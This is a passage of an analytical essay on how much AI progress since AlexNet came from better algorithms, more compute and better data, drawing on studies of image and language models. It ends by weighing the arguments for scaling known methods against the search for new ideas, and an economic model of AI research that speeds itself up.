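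However, this trend is a single steep step. Over the whole period from 2010 to 2012, the error rate of hand-designed systems fell by only 2.0 points, from 28.2% to 26.2%. At that pace, AlexNet's lead over the best of them equals about 10 years of progress in percentage points, 13 by the logarithm and 17 by the reciprocal. Including one more competition reverses the conclusion on two of the three measures.

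AI Impacts' figures show how surprising the 2012 result should have been to someone who had extended the line from 2010 and 2011. The longer figures are closer to the situation of a researcher in Florence deciding whether to keep working on hand-designed features. Neither set shows how fast neural networks were improving. The Lugano team had been setting records since early 2011, and if it had entered the competition that year, the change would probably have looked more gradual.

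### Whether the benchmark narrowed the field

A benchmark with this much influence can also narrow research, because people stop working on methods that do not raise the score. The ImageNet competition ranked classifiers by accuracy alone, so a team got no credit for a system that trained with little computing power, needed few labels or could explain its answers. Many of the objectors in Florence cared most about explanation. By 2014, nearly every team in the competition entered a convolutional network.

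There was also a danger that programs would learn patterns specific to ImageNet that did not hold for other pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues cite work by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, who had shown in 2011 that a program could often tell which dataset a picture came from, and that classifiers did worse on pictures from datasets they had not been trained on. R-CNN's success on PASCAL VOC reduced this concern but did not remove it, because both datasets consist largely of photographs that people had chosen to put on the web.

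But benchmarks before ImageNet had also narrowed the field, in the opposite direction. Any test with a fixed training set favours methods that suit that amount of data, and Caltech-101, with few pictures per category, had favoured fixed features. ImageNet did not exclude later rivals, since vision transformers gained acceptance partly through their scores on it.

Relying on a single benchmark seems more dangerous than using benchmarks in general. As late as 2013, a network much like AlexNet trained only on Caltech-101 scored lower on that benchmark than systems with fixed features had years earlier. Researchers who looked only at Caltech-101 would have had no reason to change their methods.

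## How much of the progress since 2012 came from algorithms

Researchers have used the published size, training data and accuracy of hundreds of networks to estimate how much of the progress since 2012 came from better methods and how much from more computing power. In image recognition, the two seem to have contributed about equally. Recent work on language models complicates this estimate by suggesting that a new method can help several times as much on a large computer as on a small one. If the same was true of convolutional networks, it would help explain why so many people underrated them.

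### Effective compute

A better method reaches the same accuracy with less training compute, so researchers measure algorithmic progress by the compute it saves. If an old method needs $C_{\text{old}}$ operations to reach some accuracy and a new one needs $C_{\text{new}}$, the efficiency gain is $g = C_{\text{old}}/C_{\text{new}}$. A training run that uses the new method and $C$ operations then has an effective compute of

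$$C_{\text{eff}} = g \times C.$$

Suppose a new method needs only a quarter of the old method's compute to train an equally good network, so that $g = 4$, and a laboratory also buys ten times as much computing power. The laboratory's effective compute rises by a factor of 40, because it would have needed 40 times its original compute to get the same result with the old method.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applied this idea to the largest AI training runs. These runs used about 300,000 times as much compute in 2018 as in 2012, and image-recognition methods had become 25 times as efficient, so effective compute had grown by a factor of 7.5 million. Multiplying the two numbers assumes that $g$ is the same for small and large runs. Epoch AI illustrated this assumption in a February 2026 review with a graph in which capability rises along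 a line as compute grows, and a new method shifts the whole line to the left without changing its slope.

### Image recognition from 2012 to 2022

Hernandez and Brown measured $g$ for image recognition by retraining AlexNet and a series of newer networks from published code and counting the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The table lists the networks that set a new efficiency record. Its last column is the product of the two before it, apart from rounding.

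| Network | Year | Saving in passes through the images | Saving in arithmetic per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet, version 2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet did more arithmetic per pass than AlexNet but needed only an eleventh as many passes. Over seven years, the compute required fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Chips improving at the pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times as efficient over the same period. Hernandez and Brown attribute the savings to residual connections, batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network), sparser connections, automated searches for good designs, and better-chosen network sizes. They tested only some of these changes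 separately and relied mostly on less direct evidence.

The factor of 44 is approximate. AlexNet came within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the factor would have been 30 if training had stopped there. For the newer networks, shrinking the step size more smoothly during training often changed the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

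The choice of accuracy target matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the compute needed to get 60% of ImageNet's pictures right on the first guess, roughly AlexNet's level, halved every 7.7 months. For 88%, they estimated a halving time of less than one month. A hard target makes algorithmic progress look faster because older networks would have needed enormous amounts of compute to reach it, if they could have reached it at all.

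They therefore based their main estimate on more than a single target, fitting one formula to the published results of more than a hundred image classifiers. The formula relates accuracy to training compute, the number of training images, and the year of publication, which stands in for the quality of the methods. They estimate that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. This interval is wide, meaning that methods made training anywhere from 1.4 to 8 times as efficient every year.

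### Dividing the credit between methods and compute

Better methods and more compute multiply each other's effects rather than adding to them, so the share of progress credited to each depends on which is counted first. Suppose a better method doubles training efficiency while compute grows fiftyfold. Effective compute rises from 1 unit to 100, a gain of 99. If the method is counted first, it adds 1 unit and the extra compute adds 98, so the method's share is 1%. If the compute is counted first, it adds 49 units and the method adds 50, so the method's share is 51%.

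Shapley values, which come from the theory of how partners should divide a joint profit, average the contributions over all possible orders. If $v$ is the effective compute after the changes named in brackets, the method's contribution is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{method}) - v(\text{neither})\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{compute})\bigr] = \tfrac12(2-1) + \tfrac12(100-50) = 25.5,$$

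or 26% of the gain. Another common approach is to compare logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so that the order no longer matters. The method's share is then $\log 2/\log 100$, or 15%. Since 1%, 15%, 26% and 51% all describe the same facts, any such split is partly a convention.

Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to divide the improvement in accuracy among methods, compute and data. This means averaging each factor's contribution over the six orders in which the three can be added. ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 in the table are convolutional networks from 2015 and 2016. Google trained BiT-L, a convolutional network, and ViT-H/14, a vision transformer, on its private collection of 300 million images.

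| From | To | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-H/14 | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Methods contributed most in the first few years after AlexNet, while compute and data contributed more later. The result is fairly robust, because the shares moved by less than three percentage points when Erdil and Besiroglu measured progress by the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) instead of by accuracy.

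On a logarithmic scale, Hernandez and Brown's 25-fold gain from methods is only 20% of the 7.5-million-fold gain in effective compute. The share is this small mainly because their compute figure comes from the largest training runs of any kind, including those for game-playing programs, and these runs grew much faster than those for image classifiers. Even a well-defined split between methods and compute therefore depends on which systems it covers.

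### An estimated 22,000-fold gain in language models

A language model learns to predict the next token in a text (a word or piece of a word). Its loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula like Erdil and Besiroglu's to 231 language models. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

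If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, methods became about 22,000 times as efficient. Over the same period, the compute laboratories actually used grew about a million-fold. In a Shapley value analysis, larger models and datasets accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement, depending on the models compared, and better methods accounted for the rest. Ho and colleagues were cautious about the factor of 22,000 because no two models in their data differed in efficiency by even a factor of 10,000.

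In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the inventions of the period could account for a gain that large. They trained a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters, then replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. For each version, they retuned the step size and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same loss.

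| Modern component | Older component | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.2× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.4× |
| Cosine schedule for the step size | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |
| Rescaling signals before each operation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.9× |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.7× to 1.9× |

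These savings are small, and they overlap. If the savings from the first four changes multiplied, they would come to a factor of 3.4. But a transformer with all four older components needed only 1.3 times as much compute as the modern version. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing one old component in a modern transformer to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably work worse there than in the car it was built for, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Adding up the separate effects of AlexNet's components could exaggerate their contribution in the same way.

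Together, the changes the researchers tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. From other studies, they estimated that further inventions would add less than another factor of 10. These include the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token and saves at most about half the compute. That leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

### Two improvements whose value grows with scale

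Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing factor when they compared methods at several sizes. Before the transformer arrived in 2017, many leading language models were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier tokens. The team trained transformers and LSTMs on the same web text. A transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP matched an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as much compute, and one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP matched an LSTM trained with 26 times as much.

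For each kind of network, the best loss $L$ that a given compute $C$ could buy fell along a smooth curve,

$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

The 1.9 is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. In a revised version of the paper, the exponent $\alpha$ is 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the LSTM's compute shows how the transformer's advantage grows:

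$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{transformer}}} \;\propto\; C_{\text{transformer}}^{\,0.093/0.067\;-\;1} \approx C_{\text{transformer}}^{\,0.39}.$$

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4, which makes the transformer a scale-dependent improvement. The gain from the components in the table above hardly changed with size, because a transformer with the older components had nearly the same exponent as the modern one.

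The other scale-dependent improvement corrected how laboratories allocated their compute. Training a transformer takes about $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, so additional compute can go toward a larger model or more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into parameters. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow at the same rate, a rule named after their model, Chinchilla.

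Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute wasted by following the earlier advice. The waste was negligible at 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 10²¹ FLOP, a laboratory used about 1.8 times as much compute as necessary, and at 10²³ FLOP about seven times as much. The mistake wasted little compute until models became very large, which may be why nobody corrected it sooner.

The team then extended all the curves to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they took as the scale of a leading model in 2025. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 846, the 2022 correction nearly 10, and everything else about 2.7, for a combined factor of 21,400. The first two, which both depend on scale, account for 91% of the total, measured by logarithms.

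For 2023, when leading models were smaller, the total is 6,930, about a third of Ho and colleagues' estimate. The revised version of the paper gives the transformer an advantage of 7.9 at the smallest scale and lowers the 2023 total to 3,360, but the same two changes account for most of the total.

This makes a yearly rate of algorithmic progress hard to define. Steven Byrnes, who says he is no expert on language models, gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). If everyone had switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, then kept the method fixed while making the models larger, the transformers' advantage over LSTMs would have grown every year. Anyone using Ho and colleagues' approach would have recorded steady algorithmic progress, although nobody had invented anything since 2018.

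The curves from Gundlach and colleagues also show that measured progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but it shows no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

### How reliable the extrapolation is

Epoch AI's review gives several reasons not to rely too heavily on these results. The LSTMs in the experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying the comparison at 10²³ FLOP extends it by more than five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents become very large errors in the total. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total for 2023 then ranged from 485 to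 35,860, compared with their central figure of 3,360.

Part of the transformer's advantage may also reflect better tuning. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs. Poor tuning can make a method look worse than it is. Plain gradient descent, for example, had a reputation for training transformers badly until researchers found that small batches and high momentum removed most of its disadvantage. Earlier findings on exponents are also mixed. According to Gundlach and colleagues, one study of speech recognition found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, but other studies found that design changes made little difference to the slope.

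The advantage more than quadrupled as compute rose thirtyfold, which is good evidence that it grows with compute within the measured range. Its size in today's largest models is much less certain.

### How much of the gain came from better data

Most estimates of algorithmic progress count every gain that compute cannot explain, including gains from better training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that this makes the term "algorithmic progress" misleading. Epoch AI largely agrees and prefers the term "software progress". It points out that language models used to be trained on barely filtered web pages but are now trained on carefully selected text, much of it written by other models for training. DistilBERT, an early example of a model that learned from another, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it imitated, with about 3% of that model's training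 compute. Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in data.

Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000, or 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests roughly dividing this difference into a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for software that uses the hardware better, and 8 for better data. He chose these guesses to multiply to 600, so they show only that such a division is plausible. He also estimates that changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and good settings for it, have probably saved less than a factor of 10.

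*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, is the best direct test so far. The experimenters took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while the same switch in recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

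If the two savings were independent, they would multiply to a factor of about 44. The measured joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. The savings from text and recipes therefore overlapped, much as those from the components did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment.

The experimenters expect clean data to matter less in larger models, which have capacity to spare for poor text. They also think many changes to the training recipes were valuable because they kept very large runs from breaking down, an effect that small runs cannot show. Their result is strong evidence that, in small models, data accounts for much of what researchers had called algorithmic progress, but it is weaker evidence about large models. It also fits the history of ImageNet, which owed much of its value to the people who checked the pictures.

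### The leading models and the rest

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected the training compute of 809 language models released from October 2022 to March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They expressed the log-odds of a correct answer as a sum of four terms, for compute, release period, developer, and factors specific to each model.

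Over roughly a year and a half, improvements shared by the whole field reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. But the compute behind the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

Among smaller models, methods mattered much more. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell by a factor of 50. Microsoft got about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers did. Its Phi models, which Millidge cites as an example of what synthetic text can do, may explain part of that lead. If so, the figure overstates Microsoft's efficiency, because the formula for training compute doesn't count the work of producing the text.

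The large share for compute may include gains that depended on the transformer. Nearly all language models of those years were transformers, and the formula gives them all the same slope, so any advantage of transformers that grows with scale counts as an effect of compute. LSTMs might have gained much less from the same machines. The sample also ends in March 2025. Early in 2026, Epoch AI observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation.

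In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 38 tests into a single scale of ability and estimated that the compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold each year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. They assumed that the gains did not depend on scale, because they lacked the data to check. The table converts the main estimates to the same unit.

| Study | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
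|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images, 2012–2019, AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images, 2012–2022 | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small models | 2.2× |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Text, 2019–2025, small models | 1.6× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Text, 2023–2024, shared improvements only | about 3× |
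| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many tests, recent models | 6× |

The estimates agree less well than the table suggests, because some include data and others do not, and most have very wide margins of error. Epoch AI's reviewer, who helped produce two of them, also accepts a criticism from the researcher Parker Whitfill. The laboratories with the biggest computers also tend to have the best methods, so a statistical formula can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. In some cases, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. The reviewer's best guess, which includes the extra training that models now receive after learning to predict text, is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

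### Whether convolutional networks had a scale-dependent advantage

If a method's advantage grows with compute, small experiments will understate it, and the method can even perform worse than its rival in them. A researcher limited to 10¹⁵ FLOP would have seen a transformer match an LSTM with about a sixth of the compute, and could not have known that the saving would be far larger at greater scale.

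Erdil and Besiroglu mention that a miniature vision transformer performed badly when Karpathy gave it the same compute as LeCun's 1989 network. In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' experiments, too, the transformer overtook a convolutional network, then the established method for image recognition, only when the training set was very large.

The evidence that convolutional networks had the same kind of advantage over hand-designed features is indirect. In LeCun's 2008 results, his networks lost with the smallest training set and won by the most with the largest, but the task changed along with the amount of data. The template-based detectors also levelled off as pictures were added, while a convolutional one kept improving.

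However, convolutional networks were useful even at small scale, as their early results on images of digits and toys showed. Small experiments were misleading mainly when they used varied photographs, the kind of image most vision researchers cared about. Even then, the problem may have been too few examples more than too little compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues gave larger models more of both.

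The studies of progress since 2012 do not settle the matter either, because they start from AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown believed that AlexNet was much more efficient than earlier systems, but they did not try to measure the gain. Measuring it would require estimating how much compute a hand-designed system would have needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. If the accuracy of such systems levels off below AlexNet's, no amount of compute would be enough and $g$ has no finite value. Their accuracy may not have levelled off by 2012, since it was still improving quickly on the 10,000-category subset of ImageNet.

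A direct test would be to train both kinds of system on larger and larger samples of the same photographs, tune each carefully at every size, and compare the slopes of the two curves. This would need little computing power by current standards. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight GPUs.

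## What the history implies about ideas in hand versus scale

People have drawn three lessons about the future of AI from AlexNet. Some conclude that existing methods will go far enough with more computing power. Others suspect that researchers are neglecting good methods today, as they neglected convolutional networks in 2005. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, argues that computing power is now plentiful and that a lack of new ideas is again limiting progress. Which view is right affects how laboratories should spend their money, and it matters even more for forecasts of what will happen when AI systems take over AI research.

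### Known ideas and more computing power

The basic method of 2012 was more than twenty years old and had been held back mainly by a lack of computing power and data. Training AlexNet took nearly eight million times as much computation as training the postcode network of 1989. This history supports the first part of the argument for scale, but the argument also assumes that today's methods are like the convolutional networks of 1989 and need only bigger computers, which is doubtful.

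Anyone acting on that assumption in 2016 would have built ever larger LSTMs, since the transformer did not yet exist. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that an LSTM would need several hundred times as much computation as a transformer to match a leading model of 2025.

Defenders can reply that the transformer is now one of the ideas in hand. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Between those dates, however, laboratories began training models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI thinks this training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. The improvement therefore required both larger models and a new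 way of training them.

Today's methods may still go a long way, but they also lack the reserve of cheap computing power that convolutional networks had. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010. At that pace, another eight-million-fold increase would take ten to twelve years. But the postcode network started from a single workstation, and its successors could grow that much and still fit in a bedroom. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP already costs about $105 million to train, by MIT FutureTech's estimate. A training run eight million times larger would cost about $840 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. If computation becomes ten times cheaper every five years, as Schmidhuber estimates, the cost of that run would fall to $105 million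 in about 35 years.

### Neglected ideas and survivorship

The case for neglected ideas assumes that the field chooses its methods no better now than it did in 2005. Sutskever's account of recent years supports this assumption. He told Patel in a November 2025 interview that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" and that everyone had started to do the same thing.

Other ideas have succeeded late. Mixtures of experts go back to 1991, but *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) explains that their success in large language models depended on ways of spreading the experts over many machines. Multi-query attention saves memory by letting parts of a transformer share keys and values. It showed little benefit in 2019, when researchers tried it mainly on small models with memory to spare, but became important as models grew.

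People tell these stories because they ended well. Other ideas from the same history had strong support or suffered from unsuitable hardware, and they did not win out when computers became faster.

| Idea | Its position | What happened as computing power grew |
|---|---|---|
| Programs made of explicit rules | Had specialised computers and languages in the 1980s | Neural networks overtook them |
| Support vector machines | Dominated machine learning around 2000 | Could not handle very large training sets |
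| Layer-by-layer pretraining | Main project of Hinton, LeCun and Bengio from 2006 | Became unnecessary for images once labels were plentiful |
| Huge networks for unlabelled pictures | Had 16,000 processor cores in 2012 | AlexNet, with labelled pictures and two GPUs, changed the field instead |
| LSTMs | Led language modelling before 2017 | Fell further behind transformers at each larger scale |
| Capsule networks | Proposed in 2017, run poorly on GPUs | Remain little used |

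Researchers who were right about one idea were not necessarily right about the next. Hinton was right about backpropagation, but he also championed pretraining and capsule networks. The table is not a fair sample either, because nobody has counted the neglected ideas of the 1990s, and capsule networks may still do well on other hardware.

Without such a count, AlexNet says very little about how often neglected ideas succeed. Suppose there were 1,000 of them in 1995, each with the same chance $p$ of proving very valuable. The chance of at least one success is

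$$1-(1-p)^{1000},$$

which is almost 100% if one idea in a hundred is good and 63% if one in a thousand is. A field with ten times as many good ideas is thus only 1.6 times as likely to produce a story like AlexNet's, so the story should hardly change anyone's estimate of $p$.

Even at the lower rate, a good idea probably exists somewhere, but that does not justify backing any particular one. An idea is worth testing if its chance of success exceeds the cost of the test divided by the value of a success. Suppose a success is worth $1 billion. If a test costs $100,000, an idea needs better than one chance in 10,000, so a success rate of one in a thousand is more than enough. If a fair test requires a $50 million training run, the idea needs better than one chance in 20, so even a rate of one in a hundred is too low.

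The value of searching for neglected ideas therefore depends on whether small experiments can pick out the good ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The opposite can also happen, as it did with multi-query attention. Convolutional networks showed more early promise than most ideas do, because they were already reading cheques and their lead over rival methods was larger on larger training sets. An idea with both signs deserves much better odds than one in a thousand.

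Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to expect few ideas without such signs. Researchers have little incentive to look for methods they cannot run, and could not tell whether such methods worked if they found them. LeCun's group did not face this problem, because its networks were useful on the computers of 1989.

### Sutskever's case for new ideas

Sutskever calls the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many things to see what worked. An age of scaling followed until about 2025. Companies liked scaling because more data and computing power reliably produced better models, which made it a low-risk investment. He thinks scaling is reaching its limits, because data is finite and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He concludes that the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

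AlexNet is evidence that research does not need the biggest computers. Sutskever told Patel that people in the 1990s had good ideas but could only give demonstrations too small to convince anyone, so computing power was the limit. AlexNet later needed only two GPUs. No experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which Sutskever estimates equal about two of today's.

The transformer's training compute supports his view. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the larger of the original models took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 47 times as much as AlexNet but a tiny amount by current standards. It translated from English to French about as well as a rival system trained with 50 times as much compute. The comparison somewhat favors the transformer because the rival combined several networks, but the difference in compute was too large for that to be the whole explanation.

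A discovery, however, takes more computing than its one successful run. Krizhevsky had time for about sixty runs in his year of adjustments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. Sixty runs on two gaming cards still took little computing power, so once experiments are counted, Sutskever's point holds better for AlexNet than for a modern laboratory.

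Patel objected that the transformer became famous only as people confirmed its value at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how Sutskever's company, SSI, would recognise the next transformer among fifty ideas. Sutskever answered that a really different approach can be shown to work without the largest scale, and that SSI's rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers. He has an interest in this being true, because SSI had raised $3 billion in total, while Patel put OpenAI's spending on experiments alone at $5 billion to $6 billion a year.

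Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of transformers and LSTMs gives some support to both views. Small runs were enough to identify the better design, but not to show how much better it would become.

Sutskever also argues from how people learn, which does not depend on hardware. People need far fewer examples than models do, and what they learn is more reliable. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but hardly for mathematics or programming, so he infers that some better principle of learning exists.

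The existence of such a principle doesn't show that progress has to wait for it. Models got much better at mathematics in the year after the interview, while still training on far more text than anyone could read. But the gains were uneven. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor. Existing methods seem able to improve models much further on tasks where a computer can check the answers. Sutskever's diagnosis is more plausible for work that people learn on the job.

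### One case and changed conditions

All three lessons rest heavily on a single event in which the methods, the data and the computers changed together. AlexNet was an old idea that had lacked hardware, a good idea that most of the field had ignored, and a set of new techniques that ran on two gaming cards. Each lesson generalizes from one of these descriptions. The transformer fits the descriptions differently, because it was a new design that researchers adopted within a few years. Its quick adoption counts against the expectation that good ideas wait for decades.

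Researchers also have better access to large computers than they did in the 1990s. The people who believed in convolutional networks then had workstations, while the fastest computers simulated nuclear weapons. Many people looking for better methods now work for companies that have some of the world's largest computers and use much of that power to test ideas. These companies can test an idea that needs a thousand times more computation than a student can get, if somebody in the laboratory believes in it. Another twenty-year wait for hardware is therefore unlikely for ideas close to current practice, but this access does little for ideas that need a different kind of chip or have no supporter in a laboratory.

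Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computation researchers had used to develop 36 innovations in two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half could have come from teams limited to the computation that trained GPT-2, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Among innovations that took significant resources, the computation required doubled every year. Small groups can therefore still develop good ideas, though this count weights minor and major refinements equally.

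### A model of AI research that speeds itself up

If a lack of ideas limits progress, AI systems that produce ideas could speed it up sharply. If finding ideas or benefiting from them requires computing power, a million automated researchers sharing the same chips would help much less.

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, describe the process as a loop. Better methods make models more capable, more capable models do more research, and more research produces better methods. Progress accelerates by itself, without any growth in staff or chips, if

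$$\rho \times \varepsilon \times \kappa > 1.$$

Here $\rho$ is the return to research, the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The second factor, $\varepsilon$, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests. The third, $\kappa$, is about 6.5, the number of points a model gains on that index when its training becomes 2.7 times as efficient.

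Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set $\rho$ at 1. The loop then sustains itself if $\varepsilon$ is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI added nothing to engineers' productivity at the start and had quadrupled it by the end, the gain Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. That works out to 9% per point, too little for the loop to sustain itself. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but also that the effect of each point has been rising, so the average may understate the current effect.

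This conclusion depends on how fast methods have improved. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates of that rate, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the estimate | Return to research, $\rho$ | Value of $\varepsilon$ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
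| 10× | Epoch AI's reviewer, best guess | 2.1 | 0.07 |

With an estimated $\varepsilon$ of 0.09, the loop sustains itself in the last row but falls far short in the first. The tenfold figure includes better data and the training done after a model learns to predict text, so research effort may also have grown more than threefold. Even so, the uncertainty about past progress is large enough to change whether the loop sustains itself.

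Scale-dependent improvements cause a deeper problem, because the model assumes that a gain in efficiency is worth the same at any scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the opposite extreme with the formula

$$C = \min(A, T)\times T,$$

where $C$ is capability, $A$ the quality of the methods and $T$ the training compute. If $A$ and $T$ are both 10, capability is 100. Raising $A$ to 1,000 changes nothing until $T$ grows too, whereas under the usual formula, $C = A \times T$, it would raise capability to 10,000. Real methods lie somewhere between the two formulas.

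They also offer the reply that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because their employers kept buying more chips. With a fixed number of chips, people or AI systems would look for methods that make better use of them, as some university groups already do.

As a rough check against the history of image recognition, suppose automated researchers in 1989 had found every improvement that people made up to 2019. By Hernandez and Brown's figures, they could have matched AlexNet with a 44th of its training compute. LeCun's workstation would still have needed about 1,450 years, but the GF11 supercomputer could have done the arithmetic in about three weeks. With enough labelled pictures, somebody who controlled one of the largest machines, as the leading laboratories do now, could thus have used better ideas to match AlexNet. However, people found those improvements by experimenting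 on much faster hardware, so automated researchers in 1989 might not have been able to find them.

### Whether advances on small models carry over to large ones

Sanderson and colleagues tested how much researchers can learn from small models. They separated improvements that help at every scale from those whose benefit depends on scale. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, explains what this implies for automated research in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI.

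Three improvements that do not depend on scale together cut the compute needed for a language model of 165 million parameters by a factor of 3.5: layer normalisation, rotary encoding of word order, and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention. Improvements that do depend on scale either did not help a model of this size or made it worse, although published results suggest that the most important ones cut compute by a factor of 10 to 50 in large models. Josephson estimates that these account for perhaps 99% of the total gain from better methods. He concludes that a sharp acceleration depends on how easily AI systems can find such advances, which are rare and hard to confirm without large computers.

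The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The team ran no large models and relied on the literature to decide which improvements need scale. Its main example also fits the conclusion poorly. Sanderson and colleagues cite speech research that found LSTMs more efficient than transformers at small scale, but in Gundlach and colleagues' small runs on text, the transformer was already well ahead.

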